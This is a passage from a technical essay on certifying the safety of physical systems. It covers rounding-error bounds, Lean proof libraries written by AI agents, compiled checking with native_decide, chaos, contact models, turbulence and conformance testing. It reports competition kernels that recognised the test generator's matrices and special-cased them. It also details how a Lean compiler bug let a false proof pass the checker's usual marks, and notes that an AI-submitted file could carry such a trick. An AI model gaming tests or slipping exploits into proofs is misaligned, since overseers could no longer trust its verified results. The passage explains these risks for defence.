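‖R − QᵀA‖ ≤ 20nε‖A‖ and ‖QᵀQ − I‖ ≤ 100nε, with ε = 2⁻²³.

These conditions limit how far the product QR can be from A and how far Q can be from orthogonal. All five leading entries met them on every official test, but each failed at least one of the 1,050 audit cases, which contained 945 distinct inputs.

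| Entry | Failures in 1,050 cases | Kinds of matrix with failures, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 155 | 9 |
| Second place | 46 | 2 |
| Third place | 327 | 9 |
| Fourth place | 3 | 1 |
| Fifth place | 357 | 10 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |

On some matrices with redundant columns, the winning entry returned non-finite values. Four of the five entries contained code to recognise the generator's matrices and treat them specially. One of these checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a known pattern, factored only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

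An engineer whose simulation used the winning kernel could have benefited from its speed without trusting it, by running the checker on every output and recomputing failed cases with the baseline. Alan Turing proposed a similar check in 1948, using the residual I − AB to bound the error in a computed inverse B of a matrix A. A formal proof also needs a bound on the check's own rounding error, because the computer evaluates QᵀQ − I in floating-point arithmetic too.

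### What the libraries contain

Bounds for such calculations are standard textbook material, but few exist in machine-checked form. Fountoulakis and colleagues found 13 relevant results among Mathlib's roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas, all in two files. One file contains an experimental model of floating-point numbers, and the other contains the error bound for the trapezoidal rule, a method of numerical integration. Other proof assistants have more, but still not much. In Isabelle's main archive, 12 of the 1,040 entries concern numerical methods, as do 19 of the 593 released Rocq packages.

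VSCL, the Lean library that Fountoulakis and colleagues are building, is meant to fill this gap. In November 2026 it had 1.7 million lines and included selected material from all 28 chapters of Nicholas Higham's *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, the standard reference on rounding errors. Its theorems build on each other. For example, the bound for multiplying two matrices uses the bound for multiplying a matrix by a vector, which depends on bounds for dot products, sums and single additions.

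AI agents write VSCL's statements and proofs. Other agents compare each statement with the textbook before anyone tries to prove it, and Lean checks the proofs. The comparison relies on the reviewers' judgement rather than proof, and several reviewers can make the same mistake. If the textbook turns out to be wrong, the library records a formal counterexample and a separate corrected theorem.

A test with 60 statements from research papers suggests that the VSCL library saves work. A coding agent proved every statement both with and without it. Access to the library cut the average time by 57% when it contained one substantial result that the proof could use, but added about 3% when it contained none.

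VSCL's bounds use the standard rounding model and assume no overflow or underflow. A certificate that uses one of these bounds must separately prove that neither occurs in that run. The library also has no theory yet of how NaN and infinity spread through a calculation, so its bounds would not have covered the winning kernel's non-finite results.

### Labelling what comes from outside

Most certificates combine proofs with data from unverified programs. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels to distinguish the proofs from the data. TorchLean is a Lean framework for running and verifying neural networks, but the labels suit any certificate.

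| Label | Meaning | In TorchLean | In a safety certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Lean has accepted a theorem under stated definitions | Backpropagation computes the correct derivatives, if each basic operation's derivative rule is correct | A record that the checker accepts implies the safety claim |
| Checked | A program in Lean has tested a finite piece of data | An outside solver's bounds on a network's output | The record of one solver run |
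| Boundary | The argument relies on an outside program under an explicit assumption | GPU code for multiplying matrices | A fluid simulator, assumed to be within δ of the exact density |

For each GPU routine, the assumption should list the number format, rounding mode, order of summation and memory layout under which the routine agrees with the mathematical definition. If engineers have tested this agreement but not proved it, the routine remains a boundary.

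The labels can change how good a result looks. On 30 verification problems for image classifiers, an outside solver reported that 13 were safe, while the best method running inside Lean established 6. The solver's results count as checked only after Lean replays its bounds. But the Lean program for these problems used fast built-in floating-point numbers, which TorchLean treats as an assumption about the machine. A single result can therefore need two labels, "checked" for the solver's bounds and "boundary" for the arithmetic used to check them.

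Removing that assumption can make a computation much slower. In one experiment on a neural controller, a search took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact description of single-precision arithmetic.

### Compiled checking with native_decide

Lean's kernel can evaluate a checking function by unfolding its definition, but this is too slow for certificates as large as the 767 MiB record that Qian and Platzer checked. Their checker therefore uses native_decide, a tactic that compiles the function and runs it as an ordinary program. If the program returns true, Lean adds this result to the proof as an axiom, and the kernel accepts it without repeating the calculation.

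The method is also used outside safety certification. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), a paper on algorithms, uses 472 generated theorems of this kind to check about 170 MB of data. It states that Lean checked these data "not by the kernel alone".

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Compiled checking used to add a general axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since Lean 4.29, it has added a separate axiom for each computation (Breitner 2026, *Heads up*). The names of these new axioms contain `_native`, and a user can click on a name to see which tactic added the axiom.

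The axiom is false if the compiled program and the logical definition disagree. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, exploited such a disagreement. Given a request for a one-byte piece of text at an enormous position, Lean's definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits combined the two results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor displayed its usual marks for a correct proof, but `#print axioms` listed the extra axiom `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it completely within five days of the report.

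Part of the risk comes from functions that programmers have replaced by hand with faster code. Each replacement must behave exactly like the original, but Lean does not always require a proof that it does. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that users were therefore trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". The newer axioms show which computation a proof relies on, but the reader must still trust the replacements that computation uses.

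| | Kernel only | With native_decide |
|---|---|---|
| Software to trust | Lean's kernel | The kernel, the compiler, the runtime and all replaced functions |
| Extra axioms | None | One for each computation |
| Independent check | Another kernel can repeat the whole proof | Another kernel cannot repeat the compiled run |
| Practical size | Small certificates | Hundreds of megabytes |

Kernel-only checking is safer but can still fail. Lean's developers fixed other kernel bugs after the one Kumar exploited in July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference, nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted a false proof based on one of these other bugs.

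How much risk native_decide adds depends on who wrote the code it runs. Trail of Bits could exploit the string bug because they chose both the function and its input. A complete Lean file submitted by a stranger or an AI can contain the same sort of trick. If the recipient already has a checker and accepts only data, the sender has to find an input that makes that checker go wrong, which is much harder, especially if the checker uses only simple arithmetic. The Lean Language Reference similarly calls fixed uses inside honest tactics generally trustworthy but warns that general use can create invalid proofs.

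### A checklist for the trusted base

1. **Read the statement.** Find the starting states, disturbances, end time, safe set and equations, and look up every definition they use.
2. **List the axioms.** Run `#print axioms` on the final theorem. `sorryAx` means that the proof is incomplete. A name containing `_native` means that compiled code supplied part of it. Any other name beyond the three standard ones is a premise that somebody added.
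3. **Look up each compiled computation.** Find out who wrote the function, whether it uses replaced code, and whether the Lean version has known bugs.
4. **Identify the arithmetic.** Note the number format and rounding rule, and whether the proof excludes overflow, underflow and NaN or merely assumes that they don't occur.
5. **Compare the proof with the program that runs.** Check whether the bound allows for fused operations and any order of summation, and which compiler produced the executable.
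6. **Label every outside tool.** Mark its contribution as proved, checked or boundary. For a boundary, look for a numerical error limit and the evidence behind it.
7. **Repeat the check.** Run it on your own machine, with a second checker if possible, and compare checksums to make sure that the data files are the ones the proof refers to.

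## When the bounds grow too wide to prove anything

A sound error bound that is too wide can keep a safe plan from being approved, but it won't cause a false claim to be accepted. An unsound bound can, because the exact solution lies outside it, as with the false enclosures from Flow* and JuliaReach.

A sound bound can be wide because the solutions themselves spread out, or because the method overestimates their spread, as with the wrapping effect. Ordinary simulations help distinguish these cases. A better method may succeed if runs from the corners of the start set stay close together while the enclosure widens. If the runs spread as far as the enclosure does, no method can narrow it much, and the engineer has to change the claim or the plan.

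### The arithmetic of chaos

In a chaotic system, neighbouring solutions separate exponentially fast while staying in a bounded region. In the Lorenz system, the gap between them grows at an average rate of about 0.9 per time unit, or roughly 2.5-fold. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, typical of double precision, reaches 1 when

10⁻¹⁶ × e^(0.9T) = 1, which gives T = 16 ln 10 / 0.9 ≈ 41.

Each further decimal digit adds ln 10 / 0.9, or a little over 2.5 time units.

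In *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system* (2013), Kehlet and Logg computed a solution up to time 1,000 with 420-digit arithmetic. Over that period, the equations magnify an error in the starting state by a factor of about 10³⁸⁸. Lorenz published solutions up to time 60 in 1963, but Kehlet and Logg estimate that the equipment available then could not follow the true solution beyond about time 25. As with the vibrating string, shortening the steps eventually increases the error. *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaos of Lorenz equation* (2013) reports a solution up to time 10,000, which required 4,000-digit precision and 221 hours of processor time.

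These computations start from a single, exactly known state, but a safety claim covers a set of starting states, and computing with more digits does not shrink that set. If two starting states differ by 0.01, the gap between them reaches 1 after ln 100 / 0.9, or about 5 time units. A solver could delay this to 41 time units by splitting the set, but it would need about 10¹⁴ pieces along the direction of fastest growth.

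Error bounds based on the worst-case growth factor e^(Lt) become useless much sooner. Kehlet and Logg put L, the Lipschitz constant, at about 33 for the Lorenz system. With 16 digits, the bound is useless after 1.1 time units, although any standard solver is accurate up to 25.

In a validated solver's output, chaos shows up as an enclosure whose width grows by about the same factor in every time unit, until the solver splits it endlessly or stops. The simplest remedy is a shorter horizon. Another is feedback. Suppose a controller measures the gap e between the planned and actual state, with a sensor error s of at most 0.01, and pushes back in proportion:

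e′ = 0.9e − 2(e + s) = −1.1e − 2s.

At e = 0.02, the right side is at most −0.002, so a gap that starts at 0.01 never reaches 0.02. Without the controller, the gap would pass 0.02 in less than one time unit. The certificate also has to cover the controller and the sensor, including how far the gap can grow between measurements.

### Claims that do not need the trajectory

Some claims about a chaotic system are easy to prove because they do not depend on where the solution is at a particular time. The Lorenz equations are

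x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = 28x − y − xz, z′ = xy − 8z/3.

Let V = x² + y² + (z − 38)², the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). When we differentiate V and substitute the equations, the terms in xy and xyz cancel, which leaves

V′ = −20x² − 2y² − (16/3)(z − 19)² + 5776/3.

This is negative at every state 39.3 or more from that point. A solution that starts within 39.3 of the point therefore always stays within that distance, and V − 39.3² is a barrier function. Kehlet and Logg started from (1, 0, 0), which is 38.01 away, so their solution never gets more than 39.3 from the point. Proving this takes only a few lines of algebra, whereas computing the solution's position at time 1,000 took arithmetic with hundreds of digits.

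The same formula bounds the average of x². The integral of V′ from 0 to T is V(T) − V(0), which is at least −1,545 for a solution in the ball. The average of 20x² is therefore at most 1,925.4 + 1,545/T. Over 1,000 time units, the average of x² is at most 96.4, whichever path the solution takes.

Tucker also proved that, for almost every starting point near the attractor, the long-run average of any continuous quantity tends to a single value. The theorem does not give that value or a rate of convergence, so a certificate for a finite run needs an explicit bound like the one above. Simulations seem to estimate such averages well. *Accuracy of neural networks for the simulation of chaotic dynamics* (2020) compared Lorenz runs in single, double and quadruple precision, and found that their long-run statistics barely differed even though the trajectories separated.

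An engineer can therefore often replace a claim about a system's trajectory with a weaker claim that the system stays within some region. It may be possible to prove that a reactor never exceeds 300 °C even if no one can prove that it is at 280 °C at noon. This doesn't help when timing matters, as when a vehicle must be off a level crossing before a train arrives.

### Switches and near misses

A switch can multiply the work even if the system is not chaotic. Suppose a thermostat turns off the tank's heater when the water is at 60 °C or more, and the temperature enclosure at one check is [59.9, 60.2]. The solver then has to follow one set of states with the heater on and another with it off. If every set straddles the threshold at each of 20 checks, the solver ends up with 2²⁰ sets, over a million. It can merge them after each check, but the merged set is wider. The usual sign of this problem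 is a run that slows sharply at a switching time.

One remedy is to prove more than necessary. If the tank is safe whatever the thermostat's output between 59 and 61 °C, the solver can treat the output in that band as a disturbance and doesn't need to determine which side of 60 °C the water is on.

Near misses are harder because a tiny change in the starting conditions can have a large effect. Suppose a mass on a spring moves as x = A cos t towards a stop at x = 1. If A is below 1, the mass turns back without touching the stop. If A = 1 + δ, it hits the stop at speed √(A² − 1), or about √(2δ). An excess of one millionth therefore produces an impact speed of 0.0014, about 1,400 times as large. The ratio grows without limit as δ shrinks, so no Lipschitz constant covers this case. At a corner, the outcome is discontinuous, since a ball that clears the edge of a box by a millimetre flies on,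 while one that comes in two millimetres lower bounces back. An enclosure that spans both heights must contain both outcomes. The practical answer is to redesign the plan so that the object either misses by more than the width of the enclosure or hits squarely.

### When the contact model has no unique answer

The equations for rigid bodies may not determine what happens next. A phone that lands flat hits the ground at both ends, and which way it rotates depends on which end touches first. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021) argues that such impacts are common in robotics and proposes a model that tries to return every physically reasonable outcome, whereas standard models assume a single velocity after the impact. According to *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts* (2019), motions with several possible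 outcomes in the model are extremely sensitive to small errors in a real machine, so choosing one outcome hides a risk.

Friction can even leave a model with no solution. Coulomb's law makes sliding friction a fixed multiple μ of the normal force N, the floor's upward push. *The Painleve paradox in contact mechanics* (2016) discusses an inconsistency that Paul Painlevé illustrated in a series of papers from 1895. When a rod slides with one end on the floor, the upward acceleration of that end is b + pN, where b and p depend on the rod's angle and motion. The floor can only push, and the end cannot sink into it, so N and b + pN must both be at least zero, and one must be zero. If b and p are both negative, no value of N meets these conditions.

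Usually p is positive, since pushing up on the end accelerates it upwards. But friction also turns the rod, and if this drives the end into the floor strongly enough, p is negative. There are then two cases:

- If b is negative, no value of N works. Without a push the end sinks, and any push makes it sink faster.
- If b is positive, two values work. With N = 0 the end lifts off, and with N = −b/p it stays on the floor.

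For a thin uniform rod, p can be negative only if μ is above 4/3, which is high for everyday materials. A certificate has to exclude states where p is negative or use a different contact model. If simultaneous impacts cause the problem, changing the machine or its posture can help. *A Propagative Model of Simultaneous Impact* (2017) shows that the sensitivity depends on the angles between the contact surfaces, and reduces it in two example systems by optimising their design.

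### What robot simulators do at contact

Most robot simulators, including MuJoCo, Drake and Isaac Sim, advance in fixed time steps. For each step, they compute a total push that roughly satisfies the contact and friction laws and update the velocities once, without following the contact force within the step. Kurtz and Castro (2025) explain in *CENIC* that these schemes give up accuracy guarantees in return for a predictable computing time.

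Shorter steps do not remove all of the resulting errors. MuJoCo and one of Drake's solvers slightly alter the friction law to make the contact problem easier to solve, which causes a sliding object to hover above the surface at a height proportional to its sliding speed. According to Kurtz and Castro, this gap remains however short the step is. The method therefore does not converge to the intended contact law, so no theorem can provide an error bound that shrinks to zero with the step.

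Kurtz and Castro also dropped a model of the four-legged robot Spot onto the ground in several simulators. With one-millisecond steps, MuJoCo's default settings let the robot sink up to 3.1 cm into the floor. Their own simulator, CENIC, let it sink 0.64 cm with fixed steps. The simulators use different stiffness settings, so the gap doesn't reflect accuracy alone. Still, a claim that depends on a clearance of 2 cm could pass in one simulator and fail in the other.

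CENIC can also choose its own step length. It models contact as a stiff spring with smoothed friction, which gives an ODE, and estimates the error by comparing one full step with two half steps. In one test, a robot dropped kitchen items into a bin and emptied the bin onto a wire dish rack. Fixed steps had to be as short as a millisecond to remove the visible errors, and the simulation then ran at about a fifth of real-time speed. With error control, CENIC removed them while running at more than three times real-time speed. This is a clear improvement for engineers, but CENIC, like CVODE, only estimates its error, so a proof cannot use the estimate as a bound. Kurtz and Castro state that CENIC does not guarantee that thin objects won't pass through each other.

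A validated solver could in principle work with smoothed contact, but it would need a good bound on error growth. CENIC smooths friction's change of direction over sliding speeds of about 0.1 mm/s. For a block with μ = 0.5, the deceleration can change by 49,000 m/s² for each m/s of sliding speed. A bound based on this Lipschitz constant doubles every 14 microseconds. Friction reduces differences in sliding speed, so a bound that accounts for the sign of the slope, like Fan and Mitra's, does not grow.

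It is often best to avoid predicting the contact. A 2 kg tool that never moves faster than 0.5 m/s has at most 0.25 joules of kinetic energy when it touches something, whatever happens afterwards. If that energy is low enough to be harmless, this part of the claim needs only a proof of the speed limit.

### The cost of many variables

A robot arm with six joints has 12 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 10¹² pieces, and at a millisecond per piece a solver would need about 32 years. Symbolic proofs have a similar problem. Qian and Platzer point out that the general procedure for proving nonlinear invariants is doubly exponential in the number of variables. A procedure that takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps for n variables would need 256 steps for three variables and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six. For linear equations, however, they prove that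 n variables require at most n differentiations per inequality.

A solver with too many variables typically runs out of memory in the first few steps, whereas the early steps of a chaotic system are easy. One remedy is to divide the system into parts and prove a separate claim for each, treating the effect of the other parts as a bounded disturbance. The tank's certificate treats the room this way. This method widens the bound, because the proof has to cover combinations of disturbances that the real parts would never produce together.

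### Turbulence

Turbulent flow is chaotic and also needs an enormous number of variables. The Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, compares the effect of a fluid's motion with that of its viscosity. U is the speed, L the size of the largest eddies and ν the viscosity divided by the density. Large eddies break up into smaller ones until viscosity turns their motion into heat. They pass on energy at a rate of about U³/L per kilogram, and viscosity takes over at the length

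η = (ν³L/U³)^(1/4) = L/Re^(3/4).

A grid that resolves these smallest eddies needs about Re^(3/4) points in each direction, so about Re^(9/4) in three dimensions. The CFL condition then requires about Re^(3/4) time steps for each passage of a large eddy, which makes the total work proportional to Re³. Doubling the speed multiplies the work by eight. Rough figures for air are:

| Flow | Reynolds number | Grid points | Time steps per large eddy |
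|---|---|---|---|
| A 30 cm desk fan, 3 m/s | 60,000 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 4,000 |
| A ventilation duct 1 m wide, 15 m/s | 1 million | 3 × 10¹³ | 30,000 |
| A wing 5 m from front to back, 70 m/s | 23 million | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 300,000 |

The largest nonlinear problem in the 2026 ARCH competition had 15 state variables, so current tools are far from able to compute a full enclosure of even the desk fan's flow.

Engineers usually solve averaged equations instead. They split the velocity into a mean and a fluctuation, then average the Navier–Stokes equations. Because these equations contain products of velocities, averaging them produces an extra term, called the Reynolds stress. For example, if the wind alternates between 9 and 11 m/s, its mean is 10, but the mean of its square is 101, not 100. The extra term depends on fluctuations that the averaged equations no longer contain, so a turbulence model replaces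 this term with a formula whose constants come largely from experiments.

Averaging the flow removes the peaks in wind speed, which a safety proof may need. Wind force grows with the square of the speed, so the force at 11 m/s is 21% higher than at the mean speed of 10 m/s. A proof may also need a link to the Navier–Stokes equations, but no general theorem bounds the difference between the model's mean flow and the true one. Even a perfect enclosure of the averaged solution would leave this difference as model error. Large-eddy simulation, which computes the big eddies and models only the small ones, recovers some of the peaks, but the modelled part still has no guaranteed bound.

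For a drone's flight path, bounding the gusts is usually better than computing the turbulence. D can include all gusts up to 5 m/s, in any pattern, and the certificate can prove that the controller handles them. Wind measurements then have to support the 5 m/s limit.

### What theory rules out, and what it promises

Some equations are hard for every method. In *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, Kawamura (2010) considers h′(t) = g(t, h(t)) for t between 0 and 1, with h(0) = 0. He assumes that g has a Lipschitz constant in h and that a program can compute n digits of g in time polynomial in n. Computing n digits of h then takes at most polynomial memory, but for some choices of g it is as hard as any problem that polynomial memory can solve. A polynomial-time method for all such equations would therefore imply that P = PSPACE, which few computer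 scientists believe. According to *The complexity of computing in continuous time* (2024), this holds even if g is infinitely differentiable.

If g is analytic, as it is for all polynomial equations, including Lorenz's, polynomial time is enough. So for a fixed equation and duration, extra digits require a manageable amount of computation.

Even a linear equation can be hard to solve for some inputs. *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (Fono, Wedlich and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every linear ODE with constant coefficients, apart from trivial cases, some smooth, easily computed input makes computing n digits of the output as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The tank's equation is of this kind, with the room's temperature as its input. The theorem does not undermine the tank's certificate, because it concerns how the work grows as more digits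 are required, and a claim about hot water needs only two or three.

Without a time limit, some questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. To prove this, mathematicians build a system that imitates a computer and reaches a certain state exactly when the computer halts. *A simple geometric construction of an ODE with undecidable blow-ups* (Huynh, 2024) gives a smooth ODE whose solution becomes infinite exactly when the imitated computer halts.

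Many such constructions depend on perfect precision, which no physical machine has. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, calls a system robust if it can reach without errors every state that it can reach under arbitrarily small errors. For robust systems, a program can decide whether one state leads to another. The problem is in PSPACE if errors of size 2^(−q(n)) don't change the answer, where q is a polynomial and n is the size of the two states' descriptions. For this result, the system must also be locally Lipschitz, computable in polynomial time, and confined to a closed box with rational corners.

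Safety claims with a time limit fare better. Platzer and Qian (2024), in *Axiomatization of Compact Initial Value Problems*, prove that every true safety claim has a proof in differential dynamic logic, and that a program can find it, under four conditions:

- The equations are polynomials with rational coefficients.
- The set of starting states is closed and bounded.
- The period is bounded.
- The safe set is bounded and open, which means that it does not include its own edge.

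Under these conditions, the solutions of a safe system keep some distance from the edge, so a sufficiently accurate approximation can prove that the system is safe. If the safe set includes its edge, a solution may touch the edge without crossing it, and an approximation with any error cannot confirm that the solution stays inside. Platzer and Qian show that extending their theorem to closed and bounded target sets would settle the long-standing open problem of whether a program can always decide if a solution meets a given plane within a given time.

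This leaves a gap for controllers that repeat a cycle, because a proof that covers unlimited cycles has to start each cycle from the same set where the last one ended. In 2026, Platzer and Qian extended the theorem to let solutions start on the edge if they move inside at once. For example, a cart on a track must stay between −2 and 2. Every half second, the controller sets its speed, at most 1 in either direction, and always sends it back towards the middle if it is 1 or more away. A cart at −2 is on the edge of the safe set but moves inwards immediately, so a proof for a single half-second cycle covers any number of cycles.

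None of these theorems limits how long the search for a proof will take. For a plan with little margin, a different algorithm from the same paper may be more useful. The user chooses a disturbance size, δ, and the algorithm either proves the plan robustly safe or correctly reports that a disturbance of that size could make it unsafe. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) gives a similar guarantee for systems with switches, if both the time and the number of switches are limited. If δ is smaller than the disturbances the real machine will meet, a report that the plan could be unsafe is a good reason to redesign it with more margin, even if it would be safe without disturbances.

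## From the equations to the physical system

If every premise of a proof is about equations, its conclusion is too. A certificate for a real machine therefore needs one more premise, about the size of the disturbances the machine will meet. Nobody can derive that size from the equations, so only measurement can support the premise.

That premise usually has this form:

> While the real state stays in a region R, its rate of change differs from the modelled rate by at most δ.

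In symbols, the premise is that ‖z′(t) − f(z(t))‖ ≤ δ whenever z(t) is in R, where x′ = f(x) is the model and z(t) is the real state. The premise is restricted to a region because a model that is accurate at moderate speeds or temperatures may be inaccurate outside that range. It also assumes that the chosen variables describe the system. A tank with hot water on top of cold has no single temperature, so the engineer has to specify which thermometer's reading θ represents.

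### How far a small model error can grow

Suppose the real system and the model start in the same state, and let g(t) be the gap between them. It can grow for two reasons. The two states differ, so the model itself gives them rates that differ by up to Lg, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The real rate also differs from the modelled one by up to δ. Together,

g′ ≤ Lg + δ.

Moving Lg to the left and multiplying both sides by e^(−Lt) gives

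(g e^(−Lt))′ ≤ δ e^(−Lt).

Since g starts at zero, integrating from 0 to t gives g(t) e^(−Lt) ≤ (δ/L)(1 − e^(−Lt)), and so

g(t) ≤ (δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

This is a case of Grönwall's inequality, which turns a limit on how fast a quantity grows into a limit on the quantity.

If L = 2 per second and δ = 0.01 metres per second, the gap is at most 0.03 m after one second and 2.0 m after three. The same modelling error would add up to only 3 cm in three seconds if the equation did not magnify it. Halving δ through better modelling delays the time at which the bound reaches two metres by only about 0.35 seconds. An error in the starting state adds another term to the bound, equal to the size of the error times e^(Lt), so a one-millimetre error contributes as much as 0.4 m after three seconds.

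The size of R also limits how long the result holds. If R extends only half a metre around the modelled path, the bound reaches the edge of R after 2.3 seconds. Until then, the real state cannot have left R, by the same first-exit argument that validated solvers use. After that, the state may have left R, so the premise may no longer apply.

If the dynamics pull neighbouring solutions together at a rate c, the inequality becomes

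g′ ≤ −cg + δ.

The right side is negative whenever the gap g is above δ/c, so if g starts at zero, it never exceeds δ/c. With c = 2 per second and the same δ, the real system stays within 5 mm of the model for as long as the premise holds. Feedback can make other machines contract too.

The hot-water tank contracts slowly, at 0.05 per hour, so each 0.1 °C an hour of model error can shift the temperature by up to 2 °C. We can also calculate how much error the safety claim can tolerate. The barrier at 61 °C tolerates less than 0.05 °C an hour, because the water there cools by only that much when the room is warmest. A barrier just under 65 °C tolerates almost 0.25 °C an hour, as does the lower limit of 50 °C. Limescale that weakens the heater by a tenth introduces an error of 0.2 °C an hour, and the claim still holds. A bath that replaces a third of the hot water with cold lowers the temperature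 by about 15 °C in a few minutes, which is far outside any δ the claim could tolerate.

### Writing the error into the claim

Engineers usually put the model error into the equations before proving anything, instead of adding a Grönwall bound afterwards. The proof then covers every behaviour that the widened equations allow.

| Form | What it covers | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Interval parameter | A constant that nobody knows exactly | The water loses between 4.5% and 5.5% of the temperature difference an hour |
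| Bounded disturbance | An influence that may change at any moment, within limits | The room wanders between 15 and 20 °C |
| Differential inclusion | Any rate of change in a set that depends on the state | θ′ is within 0.25 °C an hour of the modelled rate |

A differential inclusion has the form x′ ∈ F(x), where F(x) is a set of rates instead of a single rate. If F(x) contains every rate within δ of f(x), the premise above means that the real system follows the inclusion while it stays in R. Inclusions can also describe laws that give no single value. The friction on a block at rest, for instance, takes whatever value balances the other forces, up to a limit.

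It matters whether the claim treats an influence as constant or varying. Suppose an ideal pendulum starts at rest and is pushed by a force w of at most 0.01, so that x″ = −x + w in suitable units. If w is constant, the pendulum never moves further than 0.02. If w stays at full strength but changes sign after every half swing, each half swing adds 0.02 to the displacement, which reaches 0.4 after ten full swings and keeps growing. A certificate that treats the force as an unknown constant, as JuliaReach did with the disturbances in the car problem, would miss this growth.

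### Estimating δ from tests

For the tank, an engineer could log the water and room temperatures every hour and compare each water reading with the model's prediction from the previous one. Suppose the largest difference in a month is 0.08 °C. A thermometer accurate to 0.1 °C can be wrong by that much at both ends of the hour, so the true difference could be 0.28 °C, which exceeds the 0.25 °C allowed. Comparing readings ten hours apart reduces the possible thermometer error to 0.02 °C per hour, but it also averages out short disturbances.

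A safety certificate needs a bound on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that the usual fitting methods do not provide this bound, because they minimise the average prediction error.

Conformance testing instead tries to bound the real system's outputs. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) uses a condition called reachset conformance, which requires the model's reachable set to contain every output the real system can produce, at every time step and in every possible test. If this condition holds, any safety claim proved for the model's outputs is also true of the real system.

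Some claims need a stricter relation than reachset conformance. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff describe a pendulum whose measured angle is either a at two successive steps or −a at both. The reachable set at each step is {−a, a}, so a pendulum that jumped from a to −a would also pass the reachset test. Trace conformance excludes the jump because it requires the model to reproduce each whole sequence of outputs. Simulation conformance also requires the internal states to match. Reachset conformance is enough for a claim that the output stays in the safe set at every moment, but a claim about the order of events generally needs trace conformance.

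In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) apply the reachset test to a car brake on a test bench. They start with an ordinary model and add bounded disturbances where it may be wrong. A linear program then finds limits on the disturbances that keep the reachable sets small but still large enough to contain every measurement.

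The data came from eight brake applications at 100 km/h, each measured for 1.5 seconds. The temperatures differed, and some surfaces had been wet or corroded. One parameter of the ordinary model ranged from 2.2 to 4.1 when fitted to each test separately, so no single version fitted all the conditions well. The widened model, fitted to six of the tests, also enclosed the data from the other two.

The statistical guarantee is much weaker than this success suggests. If p is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of tests, the expected probability that the model encloses a new test is at least

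1 − p/(n + 1).

With six parameters and six tests, that is 1/7, or about 14%. Reaching 99% with six parameters would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues say that eight tests are enough to demonstrate the method, but that a useful guarantee needs considerably more.

The formula also requires the new test to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that reordering the tests would not change their joint probability. All eight tests used the same commanded pressure, so the guarantee does not cover gentler braking. It also does not carry over to a redesigned system. When the team doubled a gain in the pressure controller's software, the pressure rose faster, and part of the next test fell outside the old reachable sets. An engineer who has no measurements after such a change can widen the limits by judgement, but then has no statistical guarantee.

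Testing parts separately makes it easier to collect enough data. Lützow and colleagues proved that when conformant models are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, the combined model is also conformant. One supplier can therefore test the hydraulics while another tests the friction between pad and disc. The combined model usually allows a wider range of behavior than one fitted to the whole brake.

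A single measurement outside the reachable set refutes conformance, but as Lützow and Althoff acknowledge, no finite number of measurements inside the set can prove it. The machine also wears as it runs, so earlier tests may no longer describe its behavior. A certificate should therefore list δ as an assumption and describe the tests that support it.

### Checking the premise during operation

While a physical system is running, a monitor can keep checking whether it behaves as its model allows. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, generates such a monitor from a verified model. Older safety monitors check a controller's decisions. According to Platzer, a ModelPlex monitor also checks the physical system's behavior.

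The monitor compares two successive states, x and then x⁺. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains how to derive the condition the monitor checks. The derivation starts from a formula that is true exactly when some run of the model leads from x to x⁺. A proof then simplifies the formula to arithmetic that a program can evaluate while the machine runs. A theorem guarantees that this condition preserves the safety of the verified model.

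For the tank with δ = 0.25, the permitted room temperatures and heating rates pull the water towards some temperature between 50 and 65 °C. It covers 4.9% of the remaining distance each hour. If one reading is θ₀, the next hourly reading θ₁ must satisfy

0.951θ₀ + 2.44 ≤ θ₁ ≤ 0.951θ₀ + 3.17.

If the temperature is 56 °C, the model allows the next one to be anywhere from 55.7 to 56.4 °C. A reading of 54 °C means that something outside the model has happened, which the monitor can detect without identifying the cause. With a thermometer accurate to 0.1 °C, the monitor has to accept readings from about 55.5 to 56.6 °C, so it might miss a small leak. The 2018 paper extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors show only part of the state.

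Some premises can't be checked while the system is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that not every verified property can be monitored at runtime. If a claim depends on the stress inside a weld and the weld has no sensor, there is no measurement to compare with the premise. When a change can be detected, the system must also work out how it affects safety. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car validated under certain weather and sensor conditions. On the road, the car has to notice when visibility falls below what the engineers assumed and work out what this means for safe driving.

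### Handing over in time

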